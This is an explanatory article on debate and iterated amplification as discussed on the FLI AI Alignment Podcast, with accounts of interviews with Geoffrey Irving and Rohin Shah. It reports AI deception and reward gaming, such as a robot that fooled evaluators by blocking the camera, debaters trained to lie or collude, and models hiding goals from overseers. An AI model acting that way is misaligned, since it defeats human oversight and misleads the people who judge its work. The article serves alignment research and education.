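# Debate and amplification on the FLI AI Alignment Podcast, 2018 to 2019

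## 2018: two proposals for supervising stronger AI, and a new podcast

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to judge without help. In debate, two AI agents argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI agent, each of which works on a smaller part of it. The agent then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with the improved agent. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018, and the wider field is now called scalable oversight. That same year, the Future of Life Institute launched its AI Alignment Podcast, which introduced the two ideas to listeners outside the field, mainly through interviews with Geoffrey Irving,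 the debate paper's first author, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

### Where human judgement runs out

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In Go, the score can provide that signal, but for many other tasks it has to come from people. A team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a small amount of human feedback can be enough. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two short video clips. Nobody had to define a backflip, because the evaluator could recognise one, and the judging took less than an hour.

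The same method failed when people misread what they saw. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators approved of this, and the training rewarded only their approval. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

That repair worked because a person with slightly better eyesight could tell whether the robot was holding anything. Nobody can judge the design of a city's transit system just by looking at it, and waiting ten years to see how well it works is too slow for training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". The usual workaround is to train on a measurable proxy for what people want, such as users' reported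 satisfaction. A capable enough system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### The debate game

If a person cannot spot the flaw in an answer, a second AI system might point it out. The alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer the reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turn this back-and-forth into a game:

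1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One agent's gain is exactly the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

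Alice and Bob can be one neural network playing against itself, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without running the debate. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also propose training a model to predict people's verdicts and judge most of the games.

Their example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The game continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Neither side lists all the considerations, such as the beaches, the month, or the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. An agent that changes its answer halfway has conceded.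 If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, Bob wins because Bali beat her first answer. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. The path is informative only because two strong opponents chose it. Similarly, an amateur can watch a single game between two Go professionals and get a fair idea of who is better without being able to assess any one move.

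Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since its opponent is rewarded for exposing any falsehood. Otherwise, the same training produces skilled deceivers. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter that could vary with the question and the judge. They also considered rewarding both agents for honest behaviour, which sounds safer, but rejected it because nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward. Without one, the two agents could collude on consistent but false statements.

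### How much a weak judge can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters can have unlimited computing power. The question is how much their debate can help the weaker judge.

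Working alone, the judge can settle the problems in the class P, those that a program can solve in polynomial time. With one helper who supplies a solution to check, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify even if they are very slow to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups. But if somebody supplies a list of names, a program has only 44,850 pairs to check. A person who approves or rejects the output of a single AI system is in the same position as the judge with one helper.

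One helper is of no use when there is nothing short to hand over. Take the question whether a certain opening move wins a game of Go. No list of moves proves that it does, because the opening has to work against every reply the other player could make. The statement to be tested has the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move such that..." and so on to the end of the game. In symbols, with *q* for the question and *H* for the judge's final check:

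∃x ∀y ∃z … *H*(q, x, y, z, …) = 1

Alice chooses the values that follow "there is" (∃), and Bob chooses those that follow "for every" (∀). Alice can answer anything Bob says if the statement is true, but if it is false, Bob has an objection that she cannot meet. Because Bob wants to win and will choose the most damaging reply, the judge, *H*, only has to check one finished line of play instead of every possible reply.

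With a single objection from Bob, the judge can decide problems one level above NP, and every further turn adds another level. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Games are linked to this class because a computer can work out who wins by exploring one line of play at a time and clearing its memory before the next, which may take a very long time but needs little memory. Conversely, by a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game of alternating moves.

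Irving and colleagues illustrate the gain by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks a false part, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false claim to point to. For numbers of 200 binary digits, the debate would take around 200 rounds, while the best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

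Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, and NP larger than P, but nobody had proved either as of December 2026. The larger gap is between the theorem and practice, because the theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who is built for the problem at hand and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the whole argument an analogy. It supports only the claim that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit a strong system to the judge's own level.

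### Pixels in place of arguments

Language models in 2018 could not sustain a debate worth judging, so the first experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, white on black. Irving and colleagues showed the debaters the whole image and the judge almost none of it, using the debaters' advantage in information as a substitute for an advantage in reasoning.

The judge was a neural network. The researchers trained one version to identify a digit from 6 randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy, and another to do it from 4, with 48.2% accuracy. They then froze both versions. In each game, an honest debater argued for the true digit and a liar argued for a false one, which the liar had to name before play began. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had its 6 or 4. They could choose which pixels to show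 but could not falsify them. The debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely won.

With 6 pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, and with 4 pixels, on 85.2%. The scoring favored the liar, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, attributes the result to images having more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game, Alice claimed that a 5 was a 6 and revealed the curve at the bottom. Bob answered with pixels from the top right corner, where most sixes are blank.

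| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names the lie first | Debate, liar keeps it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on making the liar commit to one wrong answer. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, most of the gain with 4 pixels disappeared. The debaters were not trained, but found each move by search, using 10,000 trial runs against the same judge they were trying to convince. The experiment therefore measured something close to the best possible play, and did not test whether trained debaters would play that well.

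The researchers could also learn very little about people from the classifier experiment. People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and a frozen classifier is not. The classifier could also trust every pixel it was shown, but any sentence in a spoken debate may be false. And it never had to follow a chain of reasoning. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to one inference about "forgetful functors" that the judge must check without knowing what a functor is. They expected this to leave readers uneasy, and said only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges.

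The closest they came to such experiments in 2018 was a website where two people argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything and reveal one pixel. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest debater tended to win, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent details.

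### Iterated amplification

Irving and colleagues write that they came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better. Christiano and colleagues followed with their paper on amplification in October 2018. In amplification, a human expert, *H*, works with an AI agent, *X*, and there are no opponents. Each round has two steps.

The first step is amplification. *H* receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and thinks of a subquestion that would help. A copy of *X* answers it. *H* then asks another, which may draw on that answer, and after a set number of subquestions writes an answer to the original question. To compare two designs for a transit system, *H* might ask which costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption. *H* also has to decide how much a cheaper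 system is worth against a more reliable one, and Christiano and colleagues hope that *X* will learn such value judgements as it learns to answer questions.

The second step is distillation, which Christiano and colleagues describe as supervised learning. *X* trains on the question-answer pairs until it can immediately give the answers that *H* and the copies of *X* reached together. The next round uses copies of the improved *X*.

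At first, *X* answers at random and can't help *H*, so *H* correctly answers only the questions that a person can manage alone. Once *X* has learned to answer those, *H* can split slightly harder questions into ones that *X* knows. *X* then learns the harder ones, and the process repeats, with the team of *H* and several copies of *X* always a little ahead of *X* alone. If all goes well, the final agent approximates a very large team of copies of *H* and no longer needs to split questions. The scheme depends on a person with several copies of *X* doing better than one copy alone, but the margin can be small. If ten copies together perform 10% better than one, *X* can still learn from them. To save *H*'s time, a second model learns to imitate how *H* splits questions and combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

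Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. One was to find where a given item ends up after 64 items are shuffled the same way, say, 40 times. This can be split into finding where the item is after 20 shuffles and then where 20 more would take it. The other four problems were finding the shortest path through a network, evaluating a chain of assignments to variables, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, and finding the label attached to a connected group of points.

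*X* got correct answers to full-sized questions only through this process, yet it learned all five problems almost as fast as the same kind of network trained directly on correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that the aim was to match ordinary training with less information, not to beat it. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, but it required less expert effort. Direct training used tens of millions of examples, while amplification consulted the expert between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem.

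That expert, however, was a short hand-written program. No person took part, and the right way to split each problem was known in advance. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to copy them when the splits are messy. The experiments did show that the loop is stable, meaning that an agent can learn from a changing target that its own answers help create, without errors building up until the training collapses.

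### The AI Alignment Podcast

Both papers were written for machine-learning researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change, had a broader public in mind. Ariel Conn had hosted its monthly podcast on all of these subjects since July 2016. In April 2018 Lucas Perry, who worked on AI and nuclear risk at the institute, began a separate series on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

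The first episode was the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), an interview with a doctoral student at Berkeley about inferring what people want from their behavior. The institute's page is dated 4 April, but the podcast directory Metacast (2018) dates the episode 25 April and gives its length as an hour and 25 minutes. Kumar (2018) wrote in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* that new episodes would appear in the middle of each month, with guests from governance, ethics, philosophy and psychology as well as machine learning. The Future of Life Institute counts 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020.

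Perry talked to his guests at length and let them go into technical detail, stopping them to define their terms. The institute published the episodes with a list of topics, links to the papers discussed and a full transcript, so people could read the discussion instead of listening to it. One of these pages, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), went up on 6 March 2019, ten months after the debate paper.

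## March 2019: Geoffrey Irving explains debate

Geoffrey Irving had worked on computer graphics at Pixar and on theorem-proving neural networks at Google Brain before joining OpenAI's safety team. In the interview the Future of Life Institute published on 6 March 2019, he developed the idea of debate from the observation that people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced.

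### From a flip to a counter-counterargument

One agent and one human judge are enough when the human can recognize a good result without help. Irving, for example, is bad at gymnastics but can tell when somebody does a flip gracefully. If an answer has a hidden flaw, a second agent has to point it out, and on harder questions the judge also needs to hear the reply. Each increase in difficulty adds a turn, until the debate reaches a statement that the judge can assess alone.

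Debate assumes that a good answer comes with reasons a listener can follow. Irving did not expect any "magic in decision making". He thought a very smart person with a better answer should be able to explain it. He allowed that the explanation might be a rationalisation, but hoped that hearing all the relevant arguments would still give better results than asking people directly. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he went further, saying that people and models often guess an answer from many heuristics and then write out a convincing justification. Debate can still work in such cases as long as a sound argument for the answer exists, even if the agent didn't find the answer that way, but it can't reward a correct hunch that nobody can defend.

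### A debate about quantum computers

Irving's main example was a debate among people at OpenAI. Two of them knew quantum computing, and the judge had some background but none in that field. The question was whether BQP, the class of problems a quantum computer can solve quickly, contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

A liar might begin by defining NP as the problems that fast randomized computers can solve. The honest debater points to Wikipedia, the judge reads the real definition, and the liar loses. A liar therefore has to stay close to the truth and move away from it slowly. Suppose the liar claims that quantum computers can solve everything in NP. The honest debater asks for the algorithm. A liar who replies that one may exist somewhere will probably lose, so the liar has to make one up. The honest debater can then go through its steps until they disagree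 only about some simple algebra, which the judge can check by hand or with software.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) includes the transcript of such a debate. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any setting of *N* true-or-false inputs makes a logical circuit come out true. This is nearly the same question, because a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody had proved the answer, but both debaters believed that the time needed doubles with every two to ten extra inputs. Blue argued for this, and Red, who had to lie, claimed that Shor's quantum algorithm needs only about *N*² steps. Each debater could quote one genuine sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they said could be false.

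Blue said there was no such algorithm and let Red describe it. Red said the computer starts with every input at zero and gradually drifts towards a solution. Blue objected that the drift would take exponentially many steps. Red replied that the drift sped up, and Blue asked for the exact rule. Under Red's rule, each step takes a little "amplitude" from the starting state and adds the same amount to the solution. An amplitude is a number that quantum mechanics attaches to each possible state, and its squared size is the probability of finding the system in that state.

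Blue then cited the Wikipedia sentence, according to which the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1. Red's rule breaks this law. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and the squares then add up to only 0.98. Red answered that a measurement after each step would rescale the amplitudes. Blue pointed out that the law also has to hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit.

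All the judges correctly picked Blue, including several who had only read the transcript and so could not have relied on the debaters' faces. Shortly before the end, the judge in the room complained that a lot of the discussion was "over my head". The honest side won anyway, because the dispute had narrowed to a point that could be judged without understanding the rest. This was one debate among colleagues, and Irving and Askell present it as an illustration rather than as data.

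In an earlier debate, the judge had picked the liar. The question was whether P (the problems computers can solve quickly without random choices) and BPP (the problems they can solve quickly with random choices) are probably equal. The judge said little during the debate, and Irving, who was arguing the honest side, did not realise that the judge had misunderstood the question. He never corrected the mistake, so he seemed to be defending a harder position than he was. For the satisfiability debate, the group let the judge ask questions throughout.

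Perry objected that debaters who know what the judge is thinking can also exploit the judge's biases. Irving agreed and said that how much to reveal to the debaters was an open question, but he wanted experiments to reveal as much as possible. He argued that if debate is safe only when people hide information from the debaters, it may not be safe with very strong debaters.

### What AlphaGo contributed

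Irving arrived at debate while worrying that amplification, which splits every question into parts, might be so inefficient that developers would choose faster, unsafe methods. He was also thinking about how to make answers easier to judge. One could train a module to explain an agent's answers and, if people found the explanations hard to follow, train another to explain those, and so on. To Irving, this looked like "ridiculous epicycles" with no clear end.

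Then DeepMind built AlphaGo, a Go program that searched explicitly through possible continuations of the game, both to choose its moves and to improve its own training signal. This slow, step-by-step reasoning produced very strong play. Irving saw that if one module looked for flaws in an answer and the next looked for flaws in those criticisms, the two were opponents in a zero-sum game. The endless series of explainers could then be replaced by two players taking turns, and machine learning was already good at training such players. He told 80,000 Hours that AlphaGo had given his group "emotional licence" to design alignment methods around explicit reasoning.

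He also had a theoretical reason to prefer this kind of game. When a two-player zero-sum game is small enough to list all the moves, a computer can find the best strategies in polynomial time. If there are more players, or their interests partly overlap, the problem belongs to a harder class. Games with hidden information, such as poker, also need more complicated algorithms.

The comparison with Go is weaker in two respects. A fallible person, or a model of one, decides who wins a debate, whereas the rules decide who wins at Go. A debater can also say any sentence, while a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves. Irving was confident only about games where the number of options is "not too high". The success of self-play in Go had still not carried over to debate in 2026, when he said that models arguing back and forth lose accuracy and break down after a few turns, whereas people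 can keep a debate going for hours.

### One path through 121 questions

Amplification and debate both work on a tree of questions. Suppose a question splits into three subquestions, and each of those splits into three more, down to four levels below the root. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. Amplification, carried out in full, answers all of them, while a debate visits only five, one at each level.

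The debate works like the one about counting primes. Alice answers the main question and its three subquestions, Bob picks the subanswer he thinks is false, and Alice defends it with three further answers. After Bob has made four such choices, they reach one of the 81 questions at the bottom, which the judge can answer without help.

Those five nodes are evidence about the other 116 because Bob chooses the path and wants to win. If one of the 81 answers is false, he tries to pick the path that leads to it, whereas a random path would reach it only once in 81 tries. So if Bob can always find a false branch when there is one, and he still loses, the whole tree is sound.

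The argument works only if Bob almost always chooses correctly. If he did so nine times out of ten, he would reach a single false answer at the bottom in only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of debates, and Alice would win the rest. Irving gave a more extreme case, in which Alice claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists in the world. Bob could refute her by pointing to it, but he can't find it, so Alice wins with a false claim.

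The main practical difference between the two methods is who splits up the question. In the basic form of amplification, a person does this and may leave out the subquestion that matters most. Irving illustrated this with a hiring experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers. Otherwise identical résumés got significantly more replies under white-sounding names than under black-sounding ones. Irving imagined people who don't want to be racist but have never considered that they might be. They split the question of whether to interview a candidate into smaller ones, and their bias affects each answer a little. None of them asks, "Am I deciding this because the person has a white-sounding name?", but the opposing agent in a debate can.

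This helps only if the judge is willing to reconsider. But the example also provides a way to test the method without knowing whether a candidate deserves an interview. The judge should reach the same verdict on two résumés that differ only in the name, so if a debater can win by subtly using the name to sway the judge, the method has failed.

Irving thought that debate was "cognitively kind" to people because the agents point out the arguments to them. Amplification would require training people to split questions reliably, and he was not confident that this would work. He had discussed it with Paul Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who leaned towards reasoning about how to reason. For a question about where to go on vacation, their first subquestion would be how best to decide, whereas a debate can start with a destination, such as Bali or Alaska.

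Irving and colleagues had already described how amplification could match debate by training a second agent to choose the subquestions most likely to expose a false answer. The résumé example therefore supports letting an opponent choose the questions, which amplification could also do.

### How short can a debate be?

Irving was optimistic mainly because short debates are powerful. A person usually splits a question into two to ten parts, but a debater can choose from an enormous number of replies. To choose among 1,000 vacation spots, amplification that halves the list each time needs ten levels. In a debate, Alice names the best place, and Bob names a better one if there is one. Two turns are enough if the judge can compare any two places and both agents know all 1,000.

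In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues took up the related issue of how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, they counted the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to always reach the right verdict. They proved that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough, where *n* is the length of the question in bits.

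The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Suppose that the judge's whole procedure for deciding a debate is a circuit of *m* logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Instead of having the judge run the circuit, Alice writes down the value at every gate. If she cheats, some gate's output will not follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge reads the number, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then looks up the gate's output and two inputs:

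bits read = log₂ *m* + 3

For a circuit of a million gates, this comes to about 23 bits, and for a trillion gates, about 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is close to the minimum whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question, because a judge who reads fewer bits could not be directed to every part of the question. The number needed may be higher, depending on the size of the circuit. Letting the judge pick places to read at random, and err up to a third of the time, lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

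The theorem limits how much the judge reads but not how long the debate is. Alice has to write down a million values so that the judge doesn't have to run a million-gate circuit. The theorem supports the hope that debate can take little human time, but it is little evidence for or against Irving's 2019 claim that a few turns can cover a lot.

Like the 2018 theorem, it assumes perfect debaters and an error-free judge, so Bob would always find the black swan. It also assumes that both debaters know the judge's circuit gate by gate, but nobody can write out a person's judgement in that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited power, when the judge's workings are opaque, and when questions depend on human values. They also don't know whether debates between real language models would show the same savings.

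### Answers and actions

Perry asked whether there was a gap between training agents to say what is good and getting them to do it. Irving did not think there was, at least not in the way Perry meant, and again compared debate to Go. The players in a single game are opponents, but everyone who plays Go also helps discover the best moves. In the same way, agents compete to win debates, and people get the best answers. When Perry asked how the alignment would transfer to an agent outside the debate game, Irving replied, "We don't take it out of the context."

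The agents can keep debating after training. A user in a hurry can take the opening answer, while one who wants more confidence can have the system run perhaps 1,000 debates on the question, with the learned model of the judge deciding each one. If the question is important, the user can judge some of the debates personally and learn why one answer beats another.

A single debate can also evaluate a very long answer. Irving's example was a 300-page book on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Two agents each write a book and debate which is better. If one has hidden a malicious argument in the middle, the other only needs to point to that passage, so the best opening move is to write the best book. This avoids holding a separate debate about each of perhaps 100,000 words. As with the tree, the method depends on an opponent who can find the worst passage.

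Irving expected people to use such a system mainly as an oracle, which answers questions and leaves others to act. An oracle can still control actions if someone keeps asking it what to do next and carries out each answer. This closes Perry's gap, because every action is an answer that an opponent could have challenged. But Irving would not put a human-level AI directly in charge of self-driving cars. He preferred slower tasks that leave a minute for debate. For driving, the oracle could produce examples to train a much smaller network. That network would act without debate, so people would have to trust that it had learned correctly from them.

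Irving did acknowledge a different gap, which is that training rewards agents for winning, and a very capable agent might develop goals of its own that its statements don't reveal. He wanted interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, so that Bob could point to Alice's actual thoughts as evidence. His answer to Perry therefore works only if rewarding agents for winning debates makes them honest.

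### Leaving moral questions for later

Judges are supposed to reward statements that are useful as well as true, and Perry noted that judging usefulness involves ethics. Irving agreed that a debate about what the world should do would have to cover ethics, strategy and roughly all of human knowledge. The ideal was "reflective equilibrium", the view a person would reach after considering every argument for a very long time. He did not trust this ideal unconditionally, and would reject its conclusion if that were to lock in humanity's present values permanently.

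Irving's solution was to let agents win by admitting that they don't know. He and his colleagues had described how this might work in the vacation debate. Alice can say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, but she has to defend that claim. Bob beats her by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing in Alaska's favor offsets. The judge has to reward such admissions sometimes but not always, because debate is useless if "nobody knows" always wins.

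Using several judges raises another difficulty because voters who are each consistent can together produce an inconsistent result. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it is both safe and fair. One voter thinks it is both, another thinks it is safe but unfair, and a third thinks it is fair but unsafe. A majority then finds the plan safe and a majority finds it fair, but two of the three voters reject it. Irving did not know whether people should vote on each debate or only after each of them had reached reflective equilibrium, but he suspected that some mixture would be necessary.

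He thought humanity could put such questions aside until it got through the period of greatest risk from AI. He hoped that choosing a long-term direction for civilisation was not like driving a car whose brakes have failed, when the driver must swerve left or right at once. He believed this, but called it "a very strong assumption". Perry added that it holds only if people coordinate and nobody has an incentive to go ahead alone, and Irving agreed. By 2026 Irving expected superintelligence within two or three years, and told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. He thought an agreement among fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading AI companies and a few national leaders, could still bring about a slowdown.

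## April 2019 to April 2020: Rohin Shah explains amplification, and the transcripts

The Future of Life Institute's *Our content* lists AI Alignment Podcast episodes from April 2018 to September 2020, and none is an interview with Paul Christiano, the amplification paper's first author. Irving discussed amplification briefly on the podcast. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, then covered it at more length in a two-part overview of the field, released on 11 and 25 April 2019.

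Shah was explaining other people's work. For about six months from September 2017, he had read alignment research for 20 hours a week on top of his own projects, and he later summarized new papers in a weekly Alignment Newsletter. He guessed that between 1% and 10% of people in the field read this broadly, probably closer to 1%.

### An agent that tries to help

Much of the work Shah described made small improvements to existing systems, but amplification and debate were more ambitious. Their designers asked how current training methods, if they worked far better than they did, could be used to build a generally intelligent system that stays aligned with people's interests.

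In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Shah said that both methods aim for a corrigible agent, by which he meant one that tries to help its overseer, even if it fails. An agent that buys him apples when he wants oranges is still corrigible if it believed he wanted apples.

Shah preferred this to the stronger goal of an agent that always succeeds in helping, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never make a mistake. Even sensible beliefs based on past experience can be wrong when circumstances change. He thought such mistakes would probably not be too bad, and that the worst outcomes come from a superintelligent system that uses all its intelligence to pursue its own goals.

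He also relayed Christiano's argument that a little corrigibility goes a long way. A generally intelligent agent that wants to help at all should be able to work out that its user would like to keep control of their resources, stay well informed and not be lied to, so nobody has to program in each of these wishes separately.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it is trying to help. One agent might buy apples because it has seen Shah eat them, and another because the company that made it profits from the sale. Shah hoped that interpretability tools would let people see which kind of agent they had.

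### From level 5 to level 7

Christiano and colleagues had started their experiments with an untrained agent that answered at random. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah started with a person, who is slow but whom he assumed to be aligned already. He used invented capability levels to show what each step does:

| Step | Resulting agent | Capability | Speed |
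|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A person | 5 | Slow |
| Distillation | A model that imitates the person | 4 | Fast |
| Amplification | A person who can put subquestions to many copies of that model | 8 | Slow |
| Distillation | A model that imitates the person and the copies together | 7 | Fast |

Even a perfect imitation would only equal the original, and in this example distillation loses a level. The model improves as long as amplification adds more than distillation loses. Here the fast model rises from level 4 to level 7 in one round. If a later round of amplification added only one level and distillation lost it again, the model would stop improving. Shah hoped the rounds could continue to any physically possible level of capability, with the agent remaining corrigible throughout.

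### Deliberation trees

Shah explained what the model is learning to imitate by describing a person who faces a hard question and can hand subquestions to fresh copies of themselves. The copies don't know what the first person was thinking. They can delegate in turn, until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. Shah called this structure a deliberation tree. The person at each node needs only the answers from the nodes directly below and a little reasoning.

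Each round of amplification adds a level to the tree. The first model imitates a person who answers alone, so a person who consults copies of it approximates a tree with one level below the top. A second model then learns to imitate that person working with the copies, and a person who consults copies of the second model approximates a tree with two levels below the top.

This saves a lot of work. Suppose each person spends ten minutes on a question and asks ten subquestions. A tree with six levels below the top has 1,111,111 nodes, which would take one person about 21 years of nonstop work. If a model has learned to imitate trees with five levels below the top, the person at the top can ask it ten questions and finish in ten minutes.

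Irving had compared the two methods by how much of a tree each one visits, and Shah compared them by what the human has to check. In this example, the human checks 11 nodes in amplification (one node and its ten children) and seven in debate (a single path from top to bottom). A person who looks at a node and its children can see whether the answer follows from the ten subanswers, but has to take the subanswers on trust. A debate follows one subanswer all the way down, so it can miss an error in the other nine unless the opponent chooses well. Shah added that the opponent needs access to all the information the liar is using, or it may not be able to spot the lie.

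### Does the copy stay aligned?

Perry asked why one should expect alignment to survive distillation. Shah replied that this was "an open problem", which Christiano called reward engineering. The hope is that the amplified team is smarter than the model it trains, so it can design a reward that the model can't easily game. The robot that held its hand in front of the camera had fooled its evaluators because they could not judge depth, and a more capable overseer should be harder to fool.

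However, the overseer's advantage is small. In Shah's example, a team at level 8 trains a model that ends up at level 7. The team also has to distinguish a model whose goal is to help from one whose goal is only to get a high reward. The two may give identical answers during training, so a team that sees only the answers may be unable to tell them apart, even though it is smarter than the model.

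Small failures could also add up. If each distillation had a 99% chance of keeping the agent corrigible, and nothing repaired a failure, the chance of still having a corrigible agent after 50 rounds would be about 61%. The person at the top of each new tree might catch some failures, but relies on the model for every subanswer.

Shah suggested searching for situations in which the model misbehaves and examining its internal workings. He was less hopeful about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. Nobody knew how to state corrigibility precisely enough to prove anything about it, even with unlimited computing power.

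He also warned that looking inside a model can backfire. If developers repeatedly use an interpretability tool to find and fix flaws, they are in effect training the system to have only flaws that the tool can't detect. Shah said he would be pessimistic about any system in which the tool had found 10 or 20 different errors. An overseer who corrects a model through many rounds of distillation runs a similar risk.

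The 2018 experiments don't help much here. Each answer was either right or wrong, so a model that gave right answers for bad reasons would have passed.

Shah discussed more worrying evidence in the follow-up episode, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020). Researchers had trained two simulated robots against each other, one to kick a football and the other to defend the goal. They then froze the kicker and trained a new defender against it. The new defender learned to fall over and flail, which disrupted the kicker so much that it usually failed to touch the ball. A model that behaves well in familiar situations can therefore fail badly in a strange one, and a distilled model will face questions that its overseer never asked.

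The other guest on that episode was Buck Shlegeris, who had co-written the amplification paper and since joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought that ensuring a trained system's goals match the intended ones was at least half of the AI safety problem, and he was not very optimistic that ordinary machine-learning techniques would solve it.

### Ten minutes with a geometry textbook

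Even perfect distillation would be of limited use if deliberation trees can't solve hard problems. The factored cognition hypothesis is that they can, even when each person contributes only a small, separate piece. Shah's test case was a textbook on differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. A group of people who don't know the subject have to solve the last problem in the book. Each person gets ten minutes, so nobody can read the whole book.

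The first person in the group wouldn't understand the problem and would ask what its terms mean. Someone else would look up a definition, find three more unfamiliar terms in it and pass those on. But a student who works through the book also develops a sense of which theorem is likely to help, and the group would have to convey that sense in short written answers to people who know nothing about the subject. Perry asked how the method would fail, given that proofs existed for simpler cases. Shah answered that if people limited to ten minutes can't solve the problem, amplification that starts from such people will have the same limitation.

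The research organization Ought was testing the hypothesis with teams of people. It looked for the tasks that seemed hardest to split up and checked whether a team could still do them. Shah remembered Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought talking about the geometry problem but didn't know whether Ought had tried it, and he thought it sounded "extremely hard". He believed Ought might be doing something similar with literature, having people answer questions about a book that none of them has read. The literature task is probably easier, because a team can often divide a question about a plot by chapter, whereas the last chapter of a textbook builds on all the others.

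Shah reported no results from Ought, but he was particularly excited about this kind of work. Any method that depends on human supervision has to be designed around what people can do.

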